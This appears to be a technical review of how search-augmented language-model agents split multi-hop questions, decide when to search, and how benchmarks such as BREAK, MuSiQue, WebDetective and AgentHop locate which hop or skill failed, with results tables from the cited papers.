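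To find needless searches, Wu, Zhang and colleagues cut each rollout off just before a search and told the agent to answer that step from its own knowledge. If the answer matched the one it had given after searching, they counted the search as needless. By this measure, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were needless. These rates are probably too high, because two identical wrong answers also count as a match. A search can also be worthwhile when it confirms an answer the agent was unsure of.

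When an agent took a step without searching, the team compared its conclusion with an answer from a stronger OpenAI model. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps and Search-R1 in 34%. Some of these errors may come from misreading a passage the agent had already retrieved, and another search might not fix those.

The team also compared the number of searches with the number of hops that the benchmark lists for each question.

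| Agent and benchmark | Fewer searches than hops | Same number | More searches than hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, MuSiQue | 21.8% | 67.6% | 10.6% |
| Search-R1, MuSiQue | 8.8% | 40.0% | 51.2% |
| R1-Searcher, Bamboogle | 0% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Search-R1, Bamboogle | 2.4% | 56.8% | 40.8% |

R1-Searcher's number of searches matched the number of hops much more often, but its training questions may not be the reason. Song and colleagues prompted the base model to ask about only one fact in each query, which encourages one search per hop. The two agents also had different rewards.

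Extra searches did not usually lead to a correct answer. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 was right 31% of the time when it made as many searches as the question had hops, and 17% of the time when it made more. Harder questions probably cause both the extra searches and the wrong answers, so the gap doesn't show that extra searches reduced accuracy.

Changing the reward can reduce both kinds of error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues continued training a three-billion-parameter agent but rewarded a right answer only if the model had assigned a high enough probability to every token of its queries. The rate of needless searches was 19.9%, compared with 21.1% under ordinary continued training, and the error rate in steps without a search was 34.7%, compared with 42.0%. This reward did not work from the start of training, when the agent had not yet learned to search.

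A badly chosen penalty can also replace one error with the other. *HiPRAG* (2025), which rewards individual steps, warns that penalising correct but incomplete steps discourages the agent from using its memory and leads to over-searching.

Training on questions that need no search can teach an agent when not to search. *SEM* (2025) combined a reward for efficient searching with training data that included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The resulting agent searched on 97% of MuSiQue questions but on 0.76% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which it had not trained on. When *SEM* applied the ReSearch recipe to its own data, the agents searched on almost none of the multi-hop questions or on all of them, depending on the model. *SEM* attributes the failure to unstable training on this mixture.

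It is much easier to distinguish an arithmetic question from one about several obscure people than to decide whether a third search is worthwhile. *SAAS* (2026) reviews methods for reducing needless searches and finds that they often lack a single mechanism for deciding both when to start searching and when to stop. Raising the search limit doesn't solve this problem, since most of Zhao, Ding and colleagues' agents did worse with higher limits.

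Deciding when to stop searching is hardest when the corpus has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones, especially in reasoning models and when retrieval was noisy. Models declined more often when the results contained evidence against an answer, but ordinary results rarely state that a fact is unavailable. Changing the prompts and the retrieval helped only partly. Agents can learn that some types of question need more searching, but are much less reliable at recognising when another search won't help.

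## Ways of splitting a question, and what each one tests

A decomposition gives evidence of whether an agent knew which facts it needed, because the agent has to write down the parts of the question. The number of searches it runs doesn't show this. Some methods write all the parts before searching and others write one at a time, but few check the parts separately from the final answer.

One branching question from MuSiQue shows the differences. Lightly reworded, it asks when the business that McDonaldization is named after first opened in the country where Horndean lies. Trivedi and colleagues supply three sub-questions:

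1. What is McDonaldization named after? (McDonald's)
2. Which state is Horndean located in? (England)
3. When did the first McDonald's open in England? (1974)

An agent can look up McDonald's and England in either order, but it needs both names before it can search for the date. If each fact takes one search, an agent that sends one query at a time needs three rounds of searching, while one that can send several at once needs two. A model that already knows both names needs only one search. You can't tell from a correct final answer which of these happened.

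### Cutting the question into spans

The earliest of these methods split the whole question before any search. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) presented DecompRC, which copies its sub-questions from the wording of the original question. A BERT model marks a few points in the question, and fixed rules turn the text between them into sub-questions. Marking points is much easier than writing new text, so 400 hand-annotated questions were enough to train the model.

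DecompRC receives a HotpotQA question and its paragraphs, and tries four readings of the question:

- bridging, where one part supplies a name for the other;
- intersection, where the answer has to meet two conditions, such as an actor who was in both *Stories USA* and *The Office*;
- comparison, where a program compares the answers to two sub-questions;
- no split at all.

A single-hop reading model answers every version, and a scoring model picks the version whose answer and evidence look best. Only the final answer counts towards the test score.

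The bridging rule always splits a question into two sub-questions. It could separate out the part of the McDonaldization question about McDonaldization, but the remaining sub-question would still refer to the country where Horndean is. If the supplied paragraphs gave only one opening date, the reading model could find 1974 without identifying England, and its answer would be scored as correct even though it had skipped that step.

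DecompRC's results are dated, but the comparisons are still useful. When given the paragraphs, it reached a token F1 of 70.57, compared with 67.08 for a BERT model that read one paragraph at a time. Most of the gain came from questions that single-hop models could not solve, on which DecompRC scored 58.74 and the BERT model scored 53.38.

The gap between the systems was wider on two harder tests. When Min, Zhong and colleagues replaced the distractors, DecompRC fell to 59.07 and BERT to 44.68. They also reversed 665 comparison questions, for example by changing "born earlier" to "born later", and counted the lower of a system's two scores on each pair. DecompRC averaged 55.80 and BERT 19.27. We would expect this gap if BERT often ignored the direction of the comparison, which DecompRC handles with a program.

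The right split was hard to choose from the question alone. DecompRC scored 63.59 when it chose one version of the question before answering, and 70.57 when it answered every version and then chose. Choosing the best version every time would have scored 76.75.

Splitting can also lose information. The team asked people to answer the sub-questions of 50 bridging questions without seeing the originals. Seven of the 15 failures came from the split. One original question asked which animal races for a national title at a post-season college football game. The first sub-question asked only for the game, and several games in the paragraphs fitted. The clue that identified the right one, the animal race, was in the other sub-question.

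### Scoring the plan itself

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, made the decomposition a test of its own. A system sees only the question and has to produce a list of steps, each of which can refer to earlier results by number. A plan for the McDonaldization question could be:

1. return what McDonaldization is named after;
2. return the country where Horndean lies;
3. return when the first #1 opened in #2.

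The references turn the list into a graph, with links from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. BREAK allows 13 kinds of step, including filtering, counting, comparing and arithmetic. Crowd workers wrote plans for 83,978 questions from ten datasets, and experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 plans to be correct.

Scoring a plan is difficult because one question can have several good plans. BREAK's graph measure counts the changes needed to turn the predicted graph into the reference graph, and gives less weight to replacing a step with a similarly worded one. Exact match is much stricter, and the best model achieved it on 15.7% of ordinary test plans and 8.3% of a simplified kind with fewer, longer steps. When Wolfson and colleagues read 100 of its plans, they judged 54% of each kind to be correct.

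A system can write a perfect plan and still fail to carry it out. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out that BREAK has no reference answers for the intermediate steps. If a system followed the plan above but placed Horndean in Scotland, the mistake could not be detected from BREAK's labels.

Wolfson and colleagues tested whether the plans were useful by running them as searches on 2,765 HotpotQA questions. Each row of the table uses the same type of reading model but different queries to find the paragraphs.

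| Queries | Both supporting paragraphs found | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 46.3% | 43.3 |
| Each noun phrase in the question | 40.8% | 41.2 |
| Steps predicted by a model | 52.5% | 49.3 |
| Steps written by people | 59.2% | 52.4 |

Searching for each noun phrase also sends several queries, but it did worse than searching once with the whole question, so the gain came from the structure of the plan. The gain was largest on bridge questions, where a system that followed the human plans found both paragraphs 59.8% of the time, up from 31.6%. On comparison questions, which usually name both things to look up, the rate rose only from 75.8% to 78.0%.

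### Carrying out the plan

MuSiQue's step-execution model, from 2021, receives a question and twenty paragraphs. One component writes the sub-questions, and another answers them in order. Software copies each answer into the later sub-questions that depend on it. The test scores the final answer and the choice of supporting paragraphs.

Splitting questions helped this system find the right evidence but did not reliably improve its answers. The table compares the system with a model that selects a few paragraphs and then answers in one step.

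| Model | Answer F1, validation | Answer F1, test | Supporting-paragraph F1, validation | Supporting-paragraph F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects paragraphs, answers in one step | 47.3 | 52.3 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Splits the question, answers in steps | 49.8 | 49.0 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Trivedi and colleagues also gave the step-execution model the correct split for each question, which raised its answer F1 by 9.4 points, to about 59. People scored 78.0, so bad splits explained about a third of the gap between the model and people. The rest of the gap presumably came from wrong answers to the sub-questions, but the final score does not distinguish these errors from bad splits. For example, if the model wrongly placed Horndean in Scotland, software would copy "Scotland" into the last sub-question, and the test would record only a wrong year and perhaps a wrong paragraph.

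### Training a planner

Two recent systems train an agent to plan by comparing its plans with reference decompositions. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, trained the planning and searching separately. The planner sees the question and writes two to four sub-questions, using numbers to stand for earlier answers. An embedding model then pairs them with the reference sub-questions and counts a pair as a match if its similarity is above 0.8. The reward is

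2*m* / (*g* + *r*),

where *m* is the number of matches, *g* the number of sub-questions in the plan and *r* the number in the reference.

A plan for the McDonaldization question that omits the step about Horndean but matches the other two earns a reward of 0.8. A plan with all three sub-questions earns 1, whatever their order. That is fair to a planner that looks up England before McDonald's, but it also fully rewards a plan that asks for the opening date before the agent has either name. The embedding model might also miss a swap of the two numbers, which would make the agent look for the first England in McDonald's.

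The executor, which does the searching, was trained on 14,604 example rollouts. For each sub-question, it decides whether it needs to search, searches several times if necessary, and records an answer. It then uses all the recorded answers to answer the original question. The table shows average exact match on four multi-hop benchmarks with the executor trained or untrained, and the planner trained, untrained or missing.

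| Planner | Executor | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 13.42 | 27.55 |
| Untrained | Untrained | 12.63 | 30.39 |
| Trained | Untrained | 18.10 | 33.82 |
| None | Trained | 23.52 | 29.11 |
| Untrained | Trained | 24.19 | 33.55 |
| Trained | Trained | 33.45 | 37.64 |

The smaller model did slightly worse with plans from its own untrained planner than with no plan. Training the planner added 5.5 points with an untrained executor and 9.3 with a trained one, so a good plan helped more when the agent was better at carrying it out.

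Matching MuSiQue's decompositions did not ensure good answers to its questions. APEX-Searcher's planner was trained only on MuSiQue, but the complete seven-billion-parameter agent scored 16.4% there, compared with 22.6% for StepSearch, which rewards individual searches. APEX-Searcher had the higher average, 37.6% against 34.5%, mainly because of a 17-point lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its executor was trained on questions from that dataset, so the lead can't be attributed to planning alone.

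GlobalRAG, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, plans and searches in the same rollout. The agent first writes a graph of sub-questions, then searches for each one and records its answer. A larger model supplied reference plans and answers for 8,394 training questions. One reward measures the shape of the plan as

exp(−*d* / (*N* + *E*)),

where *d* is the number of changes needed to turn the agent's graph into the reference graph, and *N* and *E* are the numbers of sub-questions and links in the reference.

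The reference graph for the McDonaldization question would have three sub-questions and two links. A plan missing one link needs one change and scores e^(−1/5), or 0.82. A plan missing the Horndean step needs two changes, one for the sub-question and one for its link, and scores 0.67.

Other rewards compare the wording of the sub-questions and the answers to them. If the agent finds McDonald's and England but gets the year wrong, it earns two-thirds of the reward for sub-answers and nothing for the final answer. The plan and sub-answer rewards count for less towards the end of training, so that the final answer counts for more.

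Luo and colleagues trained agents on the same data, some with GlobalRAG and others with Search-R1's final-answer reward. These are their average exact-match scores on five multi-hop benchmarks.

| Starting model | Search-R1 | GlobalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 23.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 30.9 | 33.6 |

The reward for sub-answers seems to have mattered most. Without it, the three-billion-parameter agent averaged 23.2, about the same as with Search-R1's method, even though it still earned rewards for its plans. Removing the reward for wording lowered the average to 25.2, and removing the one for the graph's shape lowered it to 26.0. GlobalRAG agents also ran about twice as many searches as Search-R1 agents on most of the benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from searching more.

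A GlobalRAG agent can't revise its plan after it starts searching. If its search for Horndean returned only the county, Hampshire, it would need an extra step to find the country but couldn't add one. GlobalRAG and APEX-Searcher also compare each plan with a single reference, so they can give a low reward to a valid plan that splits the question differently.

### Questions that don't name their parts

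Planning is harder when the wording doesn't reveal the parts. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues built StrategyQA in 2021 from 2,780 yes-or-no questions of this kind, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The question doesn't mention dates or inventions, so a system has to infer that it needs to find when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates.

DecompRC could not copy these sub-questions from the original question, because their words don't appear in it. BREAK's crowd workers would also have had trouble writing them, since they could use only words from the question, variants of those words and a short list of common words.

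The McDonaldization question is easier to plan for because every link is in its wording. A version closer to StrategyQA would be "Could the Beatles have eaten at a McDonald's in England before they split up?" The agent would have to work out that it needs to find when the Beatles split up (1970) and when the first McDonald's opened in England (1974).

StrategyQA supplies a decomposition and evidence paragraphs for each question, so a tester can check the plan as well as the answer. Checking only the answer can miss bad plans, because a system that guesses is right about half the time. In the original experiments, which are now dated, people answered 87% of the questions correctly and the best model about 66%.

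Sometimes even a good planner can't know a question's parts in advance. Min, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about which country the Selun is in. One paragraph places the mountain in the canton of St. Gallen, and another places the canton in Switzerland. Nothing in the question suggests looking up a canton. The agent needs that second hop only if the first document doesn't name the country, so it has to read that document before it can finish the plan.

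### Asking one follow-up at a time

Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a model plan as it goes. The prompt contains a few worked examples followed by the new question. The model writes a follow-up question, records an answer, and repeats until it is ready to give the final answer. It can answer the follow-ups from memory, or software can send them to a search engine.

On the McDonaldization question, the model might first generate a question about what the word refers to, then one about which country Horndean is in. It can then use both names in its question about the opening date instead of numbered placeholders. If the search for Horndean returns only Hampshire, the model can generate another question to find the country.

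Press and colleagues wanted to narrow the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of cases where a model answers both hops correctly but not the combined question. In their experiments with GPT-3, which is now outdated, Self-Ask was more accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and adding a search engine improved accuracy further.

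The follow-ups make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but the test scores only the final answer. A model could have memorized that the first McDonald's in England opened in 1974 and still generate sensible follow-ups that it didn't need. It could also generate a needless fourth question without lowering its score. The worked examples influence when the model stops, so a model shown only two-hop examples may tend to stop after two follow-ups.

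### Turning reasoning into queries

IRCoT, described in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), uses the model's reasoning as search queries instead of follow-up questions. The system first searches with the original question. The model reads the results and writes one sentence of reasoning, which the system uses as the next query, and the cycle repeats.

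After the first search, the model might write "McDonaldization is named after McDonald's", and then "Horndean is in England". Its next sentence could be "The first McDonald's in England opened in 1974". The model writes this sentence before the software searches with it, so the date may come from memory, and the search may only confirm it. A sentence with the wrong date could still retrieve the right page, because the other words match, but the model would then have to notice and correct its mistake. The final-answer score is the same whether the model remembered the right date or corrected a wrong one after the search.

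In its original 2022 tests with GPT-3, IRCoT improved retrieval by up to 21 points and answers by up to 15. The gains were similar with much smaller models, such as Google's Flan-T5-large, without additional training. Later results with Qwen2.5 models were weaker. In the comparison by Chen, Kong and colleagues, IRCoT averaged 14.5% on four multi-hop benchmarks with a seven-billion-parameter model, while a single search with the question averaged 20.0%. With a three-billion-parameter model, IRCoT averaged 16.1% and the single search 15.2%. Bad reasoning sentences make bad queries, which may explain some of the weaker results.

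ReAct, another method from 2022, separates the reasoning from the query. The model writes a thought, chooses an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats. For example, it could write "I still need to know which country Horndean is in" and then search for "Horndean". The thought doesn't have to state a fact the model hasn't found yet, and the query can be short. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct alone was slightly less accurate than reasoning from memory, and that combining the two worked best. That result is also dated, but most search agents still use ReAct's loop.

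ReAct and IRCoT both test several abilities together. To find 1974, the model has to identify what information is missing, write a useful query, use names found in earlier steps, and decide when to stop. The final score doesn't show which of these failed.

### Learning to split from the final answer

Search-R1 uses a similar loop, but trains the agent with rewards based on its final answers instead of relying on worked examples. On the McDonaldization question, the agent earns the same reward whether it searches for each part, looks up only the date, or happens to find 1974 by searching with the whole question.

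This freedom lets the agent use any split that works and change its approach after each result. But the agent can also earn rewards without learning to split questions at all. To find out what goes wrong, Luo and colleagues examined a Search-R1 agent's rollouts on 1,325 questions from five benchmarks, of which it answered 1,072 wrongly. In about 71% of these failures, based on their figures for each benchmark, the agent never retrieved a document containing the answer.

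A language model then read the rollouts where retrieval failed and attributed about 60% to the lack of an overall plan and 38% to searches that drifted from their target. These labels describe what the rollouts looked like, so they don't prove that a plan would have prevented the failures. An agent can split a question well without first writing out all the parts, and it can still write bad queries when it has a good plan.

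GlobalRAG's results suggest the same caution. Without the sub-answer reward, agents rewarded for planning did no better than agents trained on the final answer alone.

### Sending several queries at once

All the methods so far send their queries one after another, although the agent could look up McDonald's and England at the same time. Liu and colleagues trained an agent, MultiSearch, to send three queries per step. In its first step, it could search for the origin of "McDonaldization", the location of Horndean, and a reworded version of the whole question. It would then write down the useful facts from all the results, which Liu and colleagues call merging, and search for the opening date in the next step.

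The final answer earns a token F1 reward. If the answer shares at least one word with the reference, the agent can also earn two bonuses of 0.1, one for averaging more than two queries per step and one for including the reference answer in its merged notes. The agent can earn the query bonus with three nearly identical queries. It can earn the other bonus if its notes mention 1974, even if they leave out McDonald's and England, so neither bonus tests whether the agent split the question correctly.

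The seven-billion-parameter agent averaged an exact match of 0.445 on the seven usual benchmarks, about 0.01 above the next best agent in the comparison. Tests with a three-billion-parameter model show that several parts of the method contributed to the gain. The full method averaged 0.416. Removing both bonuses lowered the average to 0.397, removing the merging step as well lowered it to 0.386, and going back to one query at a time lowered it to 0.374.

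The training algorithm made a large difference too. The full method adjusts each reward separately before adding them together. With ordinary GRPO, which adds them first, the average was only 0.384. The query bonus is the easiest reward to earn, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it outweighed the others.

The agent may write its three queries by rewording the question, adding related concepts or splitting the question into parts. Liu and colleagues also trained agents that could each use only one of these strategies. The table gives their exact-match scores on the multi-hop benchmarks.

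| Strategies allowed | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.183 | 0.371 |
| Rewording only | 0.395 | 0.390 | 0.165 | 0.363 |
| Related concepts only | 0.398 | 0.355 | 0.168 | 0.379 |
| Splitting only | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.142 | 0.320 |

Splitting did worst on three of the four multi-hop benchmarks, probably because queries sent together can't use each other's answers. An agent that splits the Namibian question into two parts can search for the first president immediately, but it can't yet name the person whose successor it needs. Splitting was the best single strategy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many comparison questions whose parts can be looked up together. Some of the differences are small, especially given that Bamboogle has only 125 questions, but the pattern fits this explanation.

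### Which abilities each method tests

The table compares the methods on five abilities. "Scored" means the method gives the ability a separate score in training or testing. "Via answer" means a failure affects the score only if it makes the final answer wrong. "Fixed" means software or a plan written in advance handles the ability, and "no" means the task doesn't involve it. "Finding only" means the model has to find the bridge entity, but software copies it into the next sub-question.

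| Method | Planning | Query writing | Use of a bridge entity | Combining facts | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | Via answer | Fixed | Finding only | Fixed | Fixed |
| BREAK graph scores | Scored | No | No | No | No |
| MuSiQue step execution | Via answer | No | Finding only | Fixed | Fixed |
| APEX-Searcher | Scored | Via answer | Finding only | Via answer | Via answer, within each part |
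| GlobalRAG | Scored | Via answer and sub-answers | Scored | Via answer | Fixed |
| Self-Ask with search, IRCoT, ReAct and Search-R1 | Via answer | Via answer | Via answer | Via answer | Via answer |
| MultiSearch | Via answer | Only the number of queries scored | Via answer | Notes scored for the final answer | Via answer |

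## Finding out which hop failed

Suppose a search agent gives the wrong year for the McDonaldization question. Any of four faults could be the cause:

- a bad split, where the agent never asks which country Horndean is in;
- a missed document, where it asks but the retriever doesn't return the right page;
- a misread passage, where the page puts Horndean in England but the agent notes down another country;
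- a faulty combination, where it finds McDonald's, England and the opening date, but answers with a different date from its notes.

Exact match is 0 in all four cases, although each fault needs a different repair. A right answer doesn't rule these faults out, since the agent may remember the date. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), most evaluations of search agents still rely on final results, which don't show when the agent stopped or which steps it needed.

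### Asking the parts separately

One way to narrow down the cause is to ask a model the whole question and each sub-question in separate runs. Press and colleagues, who also introduced the Self-Ask method, used this approach in 2022 to measure the compositionality gap in GPT-3 models. For two-hop questions,

gap = (questions with both parts right but the whole wrong) / (questions with both parts right).

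The formula leaves out questions where the model failed a part, so a missing fact can't explain the gap. A model with a gap of 0 answers every whole question whose parts it can answer.

In 2025, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured the gap in newer models. It used 100 examples from each of four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The models had no documents to read.

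| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but Llama 3 stopped improving at 70 billion parameters. Reasoning models probably did better because they can write down the intermediate answer before using it, as search agents do. The percentages don't predict performance on search questions well, though, because two of the four tasks involve arithmetic or translation instead of looking up linked facts.

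### Comparing the whole with its parts

The compositionality gap doesn't count cases where a model answers the whole question correctly but gets one of its parts wrong. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, looked for these cases using 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions with supplied paragraphs. Software split each question in two, and annotators corrected the results and removed questions that didn't need several hops. The table gives the exact-match results for DecompRC, one of the three systems tested.

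| | Both sub-questions right | At least one sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question right | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| Whole question wrong | 3.0% | 33.9% |

Each cell points to a different explanation:

- **Whole right, both parts right.** The system may have followed every hop, although it could also have taken a shortcut on the whole question.
- **Whole right, a part wrong.** The system may have skipped a hop, guessed, or misunderstood the wording of the sub-question.
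- **Whole wrong, both parts right.** The system can do each hop but failed to split the question or link the results. These cases make up the compositionality gap, which is 3.0 / (31.3 + 3.0), or about 9%.
- **Whole wrong, a part wrong.** A missing fact or a misreading is the likeliest cause, but the system may also have split the whole question badly.

DecompRC failed at least one sub-question in half of the cases where its final answer was right, despite a gap of only 9%. The other two systems did so in 50% and 60% of such cases. One HotpotQA question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

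These shares overstate how often the systems skipped a hop. Exact match rejects some reasonable answers to the sub-questions, and when Tang and colleagues accepted close matches, the shares fell to between 38% and 49%. DecompRC also answered the full question correctly but the second sub-question incorrectly on 12.7% of all questions. The second sub-question should be easier, because it has the same answer as the full question and names the bridge entity. Sensitivity to wording explains these failures better than a skipped hop does. A skipped hop is most plausible when a system gets only the first sub-question wrong, as DecompRC did on 30% of the full questions it answered correctly.

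*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison using two models that write their answers instead of copying them from the text. One answered from memory, while the other received passages containing the answers to both sub-questions. The table shows how often each model got the whole question right.

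| Sub-questions answered correctly | Model using memory | Model given passages |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 88% |
| Only the second | 46% | 75% |

The model with passages usually answered the whole question correctly even when it had failed the first hop. This is partly because some first sub-questions require a list, and a model can miss an item that it doesn't need later. For example, one sub-question is who led France in 2012, and the reference answer includes Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. A model that named only Sarkozy failed this sub-question but still got the whole question right, because the final answer was Sarkozy.

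Jiang and colleagues also had the models answer the sub-questions in order, using their answer to the first in the second. The final answer matched the model's answer to the whole question only 36% of the time for the model answering from memory and 65% of the time for the one given passages. Success on the sub-questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles the whole question.

Asking the sub-questions separately can still locate a fault. Jiang and colleagues tested a model that was given passages to read. When trained only on single-hop questions, it answered 34.0% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 60.3% when trained on both types. It scored slightly higher on the sub-questions than it did when trained on both, so its difficulty was with the combined question, not with finding the facts. Adding training questions made by joining two sub-questions end to end raised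 its multi-hop score to 53.9%.

### Asking shorter versions of a question

A tester can also ask shorter versions of a question that has a longer chain of hops. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) has 1,305 questions with two to four hops and keeps the shorter questions each one was built from. If an agent answers the two-hop version but not the three-hop one, it probably first went wrong at the added hop.

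A language model wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, each answerable from one document, and merged them into chains or comparisons. Each merged question had to be unanswerable from memory, answerable with all the documents, and unanswerable if any one document was missing. Three annotators then checked every question.

The team tested 13 models, all using the same ReAct-style loop of reasoning and searching. The table gives results for the chained questions. "Depth reached", measured on the four-hop questions, is the average number of hops in the longest version the model answered correctly.

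| Model | EM, two hops | EM, three hops | EM, four hops | Depth reached | Steps when right, four hops | Steps when wrong, four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 2.40 | 4.48 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4o | 24.9 | 13.5 | 4.8 | 1.02 | 3.83 | 4.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.7 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 0.93 | 4.17 | 2.76 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 25.5 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 4.17 | 4.50 |

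GPT-5 typically got about halfway along a four-hop chain, while the other three got little further than the first hop. GPT-5 took about twice as many steps when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas DeepSeek-R1 took fewer steps when it was wrong. This suggests that GPT-5 kept searching after it went wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 often stopped too early. The step counts for right answers are less certain, because there were only 84 four-hop chains, of which DeepSeek-R1 solved four.

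You and colleagues attribute most failures to a bad initial split of the question. In one example, the question describes a football player's sixth career game-winning kick and asks about the area around the opposing team's city. The agent instead searched for the first professional team the player had faced, so even successful searches would have led it to the wrong city. But the question is also hard for a person to follow, so its wording is partly to blame.

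They also suggest that GPT-4o did badly because it requested fewer than two documents per search, while GPT-5 usually requested three to five. That can't be the whole explanation, since xAI's Grok-3 requested nearly five and also scored 4.8 on the four-hop chains.

### Scoring search, use of evidence and refusal

Shorter versions help locate a failing hop, but not whether the agent lacked the evidence or misused it. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduced WebDetective, a benchmark that scores these failures separately. It also removes two kinds of hint from the questions:

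- A path hint spells out the hops, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?"
- A specification hint gives enough clues to pin down the answer, such as a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife.

MuSiQue's questions contain path hints, and BrowseComp's contain specification hints. WebDetective asks simply, "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

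The benchmark hides each name on the intended path until the agent opens the page before it, so that the agent can't look up the answer directly. Kane's page leads to a brother, Chad. Chad's page leads to a stepmother, Nicole, and her page leads to her husband, Graham. The agent has to find this path and infer that Graham is Kane's father.

The builders began with one-hop questions, removed the direct link between each question's subject and its answer, and found the shortest remaining path between them through Wikipedia's links. They kept a question only if a language model answered it correctly with all the evidence but failed with none of it or with any piece missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions and accepted 200.

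WebDetective first scores whether the agent had the knowledge it needed. For each fact *i* on the path, *k*ᵢ is 1 if the agent opened the page with that fact or if its model can supply the fact from memory in a separate test, and 0 otherwise. The agent has sufficient knowledge of a path with *n* facts if

*k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ = 1.

Two F1 scores then measure what the agent did with its knowledge. The use score is high if the agent answers correctly when it has sufficient knowledge and rarely answers when it doesn't. The refusal score is high if it declines to answer when, and only when, its knowledge is insufficient. The team tested 25 models, including these four from 2025.

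| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Use F1 | Refusal F1 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5% | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 had sufficient knowledge for similar shares of the questions, but GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers. Most of Qwen3's disadvantage therefore came from how it used its knowledge. GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same number of correct answers, but Grok-4 was much better at refusing when it should. GPT-5 lacked sufficient knowledge on 42 questions, but its scores imply that it refused only three times and that two of those refusals were justified.

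The team also gave models the question again with only the useful evidence they had found. With this clean evidence, o4-mini often answered correctly, so clutter from the search was a common problem. Qwen3 more often failed even with clean evidence. The exact rates are hard to interpret because the rates for the two kinds of failure should add up to 100% under the paper's definitions, and they don't.

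*Demystifying Deep Search* used these findings to design EvidenceLoop, an agent that stores numbered evidence and checks each claim in a proposed answer against it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, the share of correct answers rose from 20.0% to 25.0%. EvidenceLoop also runs three searches in parallel for up to three rounds, so extra computation may explain some of the gain. The test has 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points.

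Some of the benchmark's inferences are also doubtful. For example, the husband of Kane's brother's stepmother is Kane's father only if the brothers have the same father. A careful agent might refuse to answer for this reason, and WebDetective would count the refusal as a mistake.

### Finding papers and using them

In a more specialised setting, *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates finding evidence from using it. Its 1,011 multiple-choice questions are based on computer-science papers. The agent starts from one paper, follows citations to one or two others that hold the answer, reads sections of them, and picks one of four options. Reading a section uses 5 of the agent's 30 points, so it can read at most six.

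GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and wrong options from the papers. Other models screened out questions with shortcuts, and seven auditors reviewed the rest. AgentHop uses two main scores:

- recall, the share of questions for which the agent read at least one section of every needed paper;
- conversion, the share of those questions that it then answered correctly.

The table shows four of the 19 models tested. The recall and conversion scores are for questions that need two papers.

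| Model | Recall | Conversion | Right answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 75.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.1% | 86.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.9% | 50.4% | 44.1% |

Gemma and Kimi found both papers about equally often, but Gemma was far more likely to answer correctly afterwards. Gemma would therefore benefit most from better search, and Kimi from better use of what it finds. Small differences in how often models answer correctly after finding both papers mean less, because each model's score covers a different set of questions. When Park and colleagues compared models on the same questions, they could tell the best and worst models apart, but not several of those in between.

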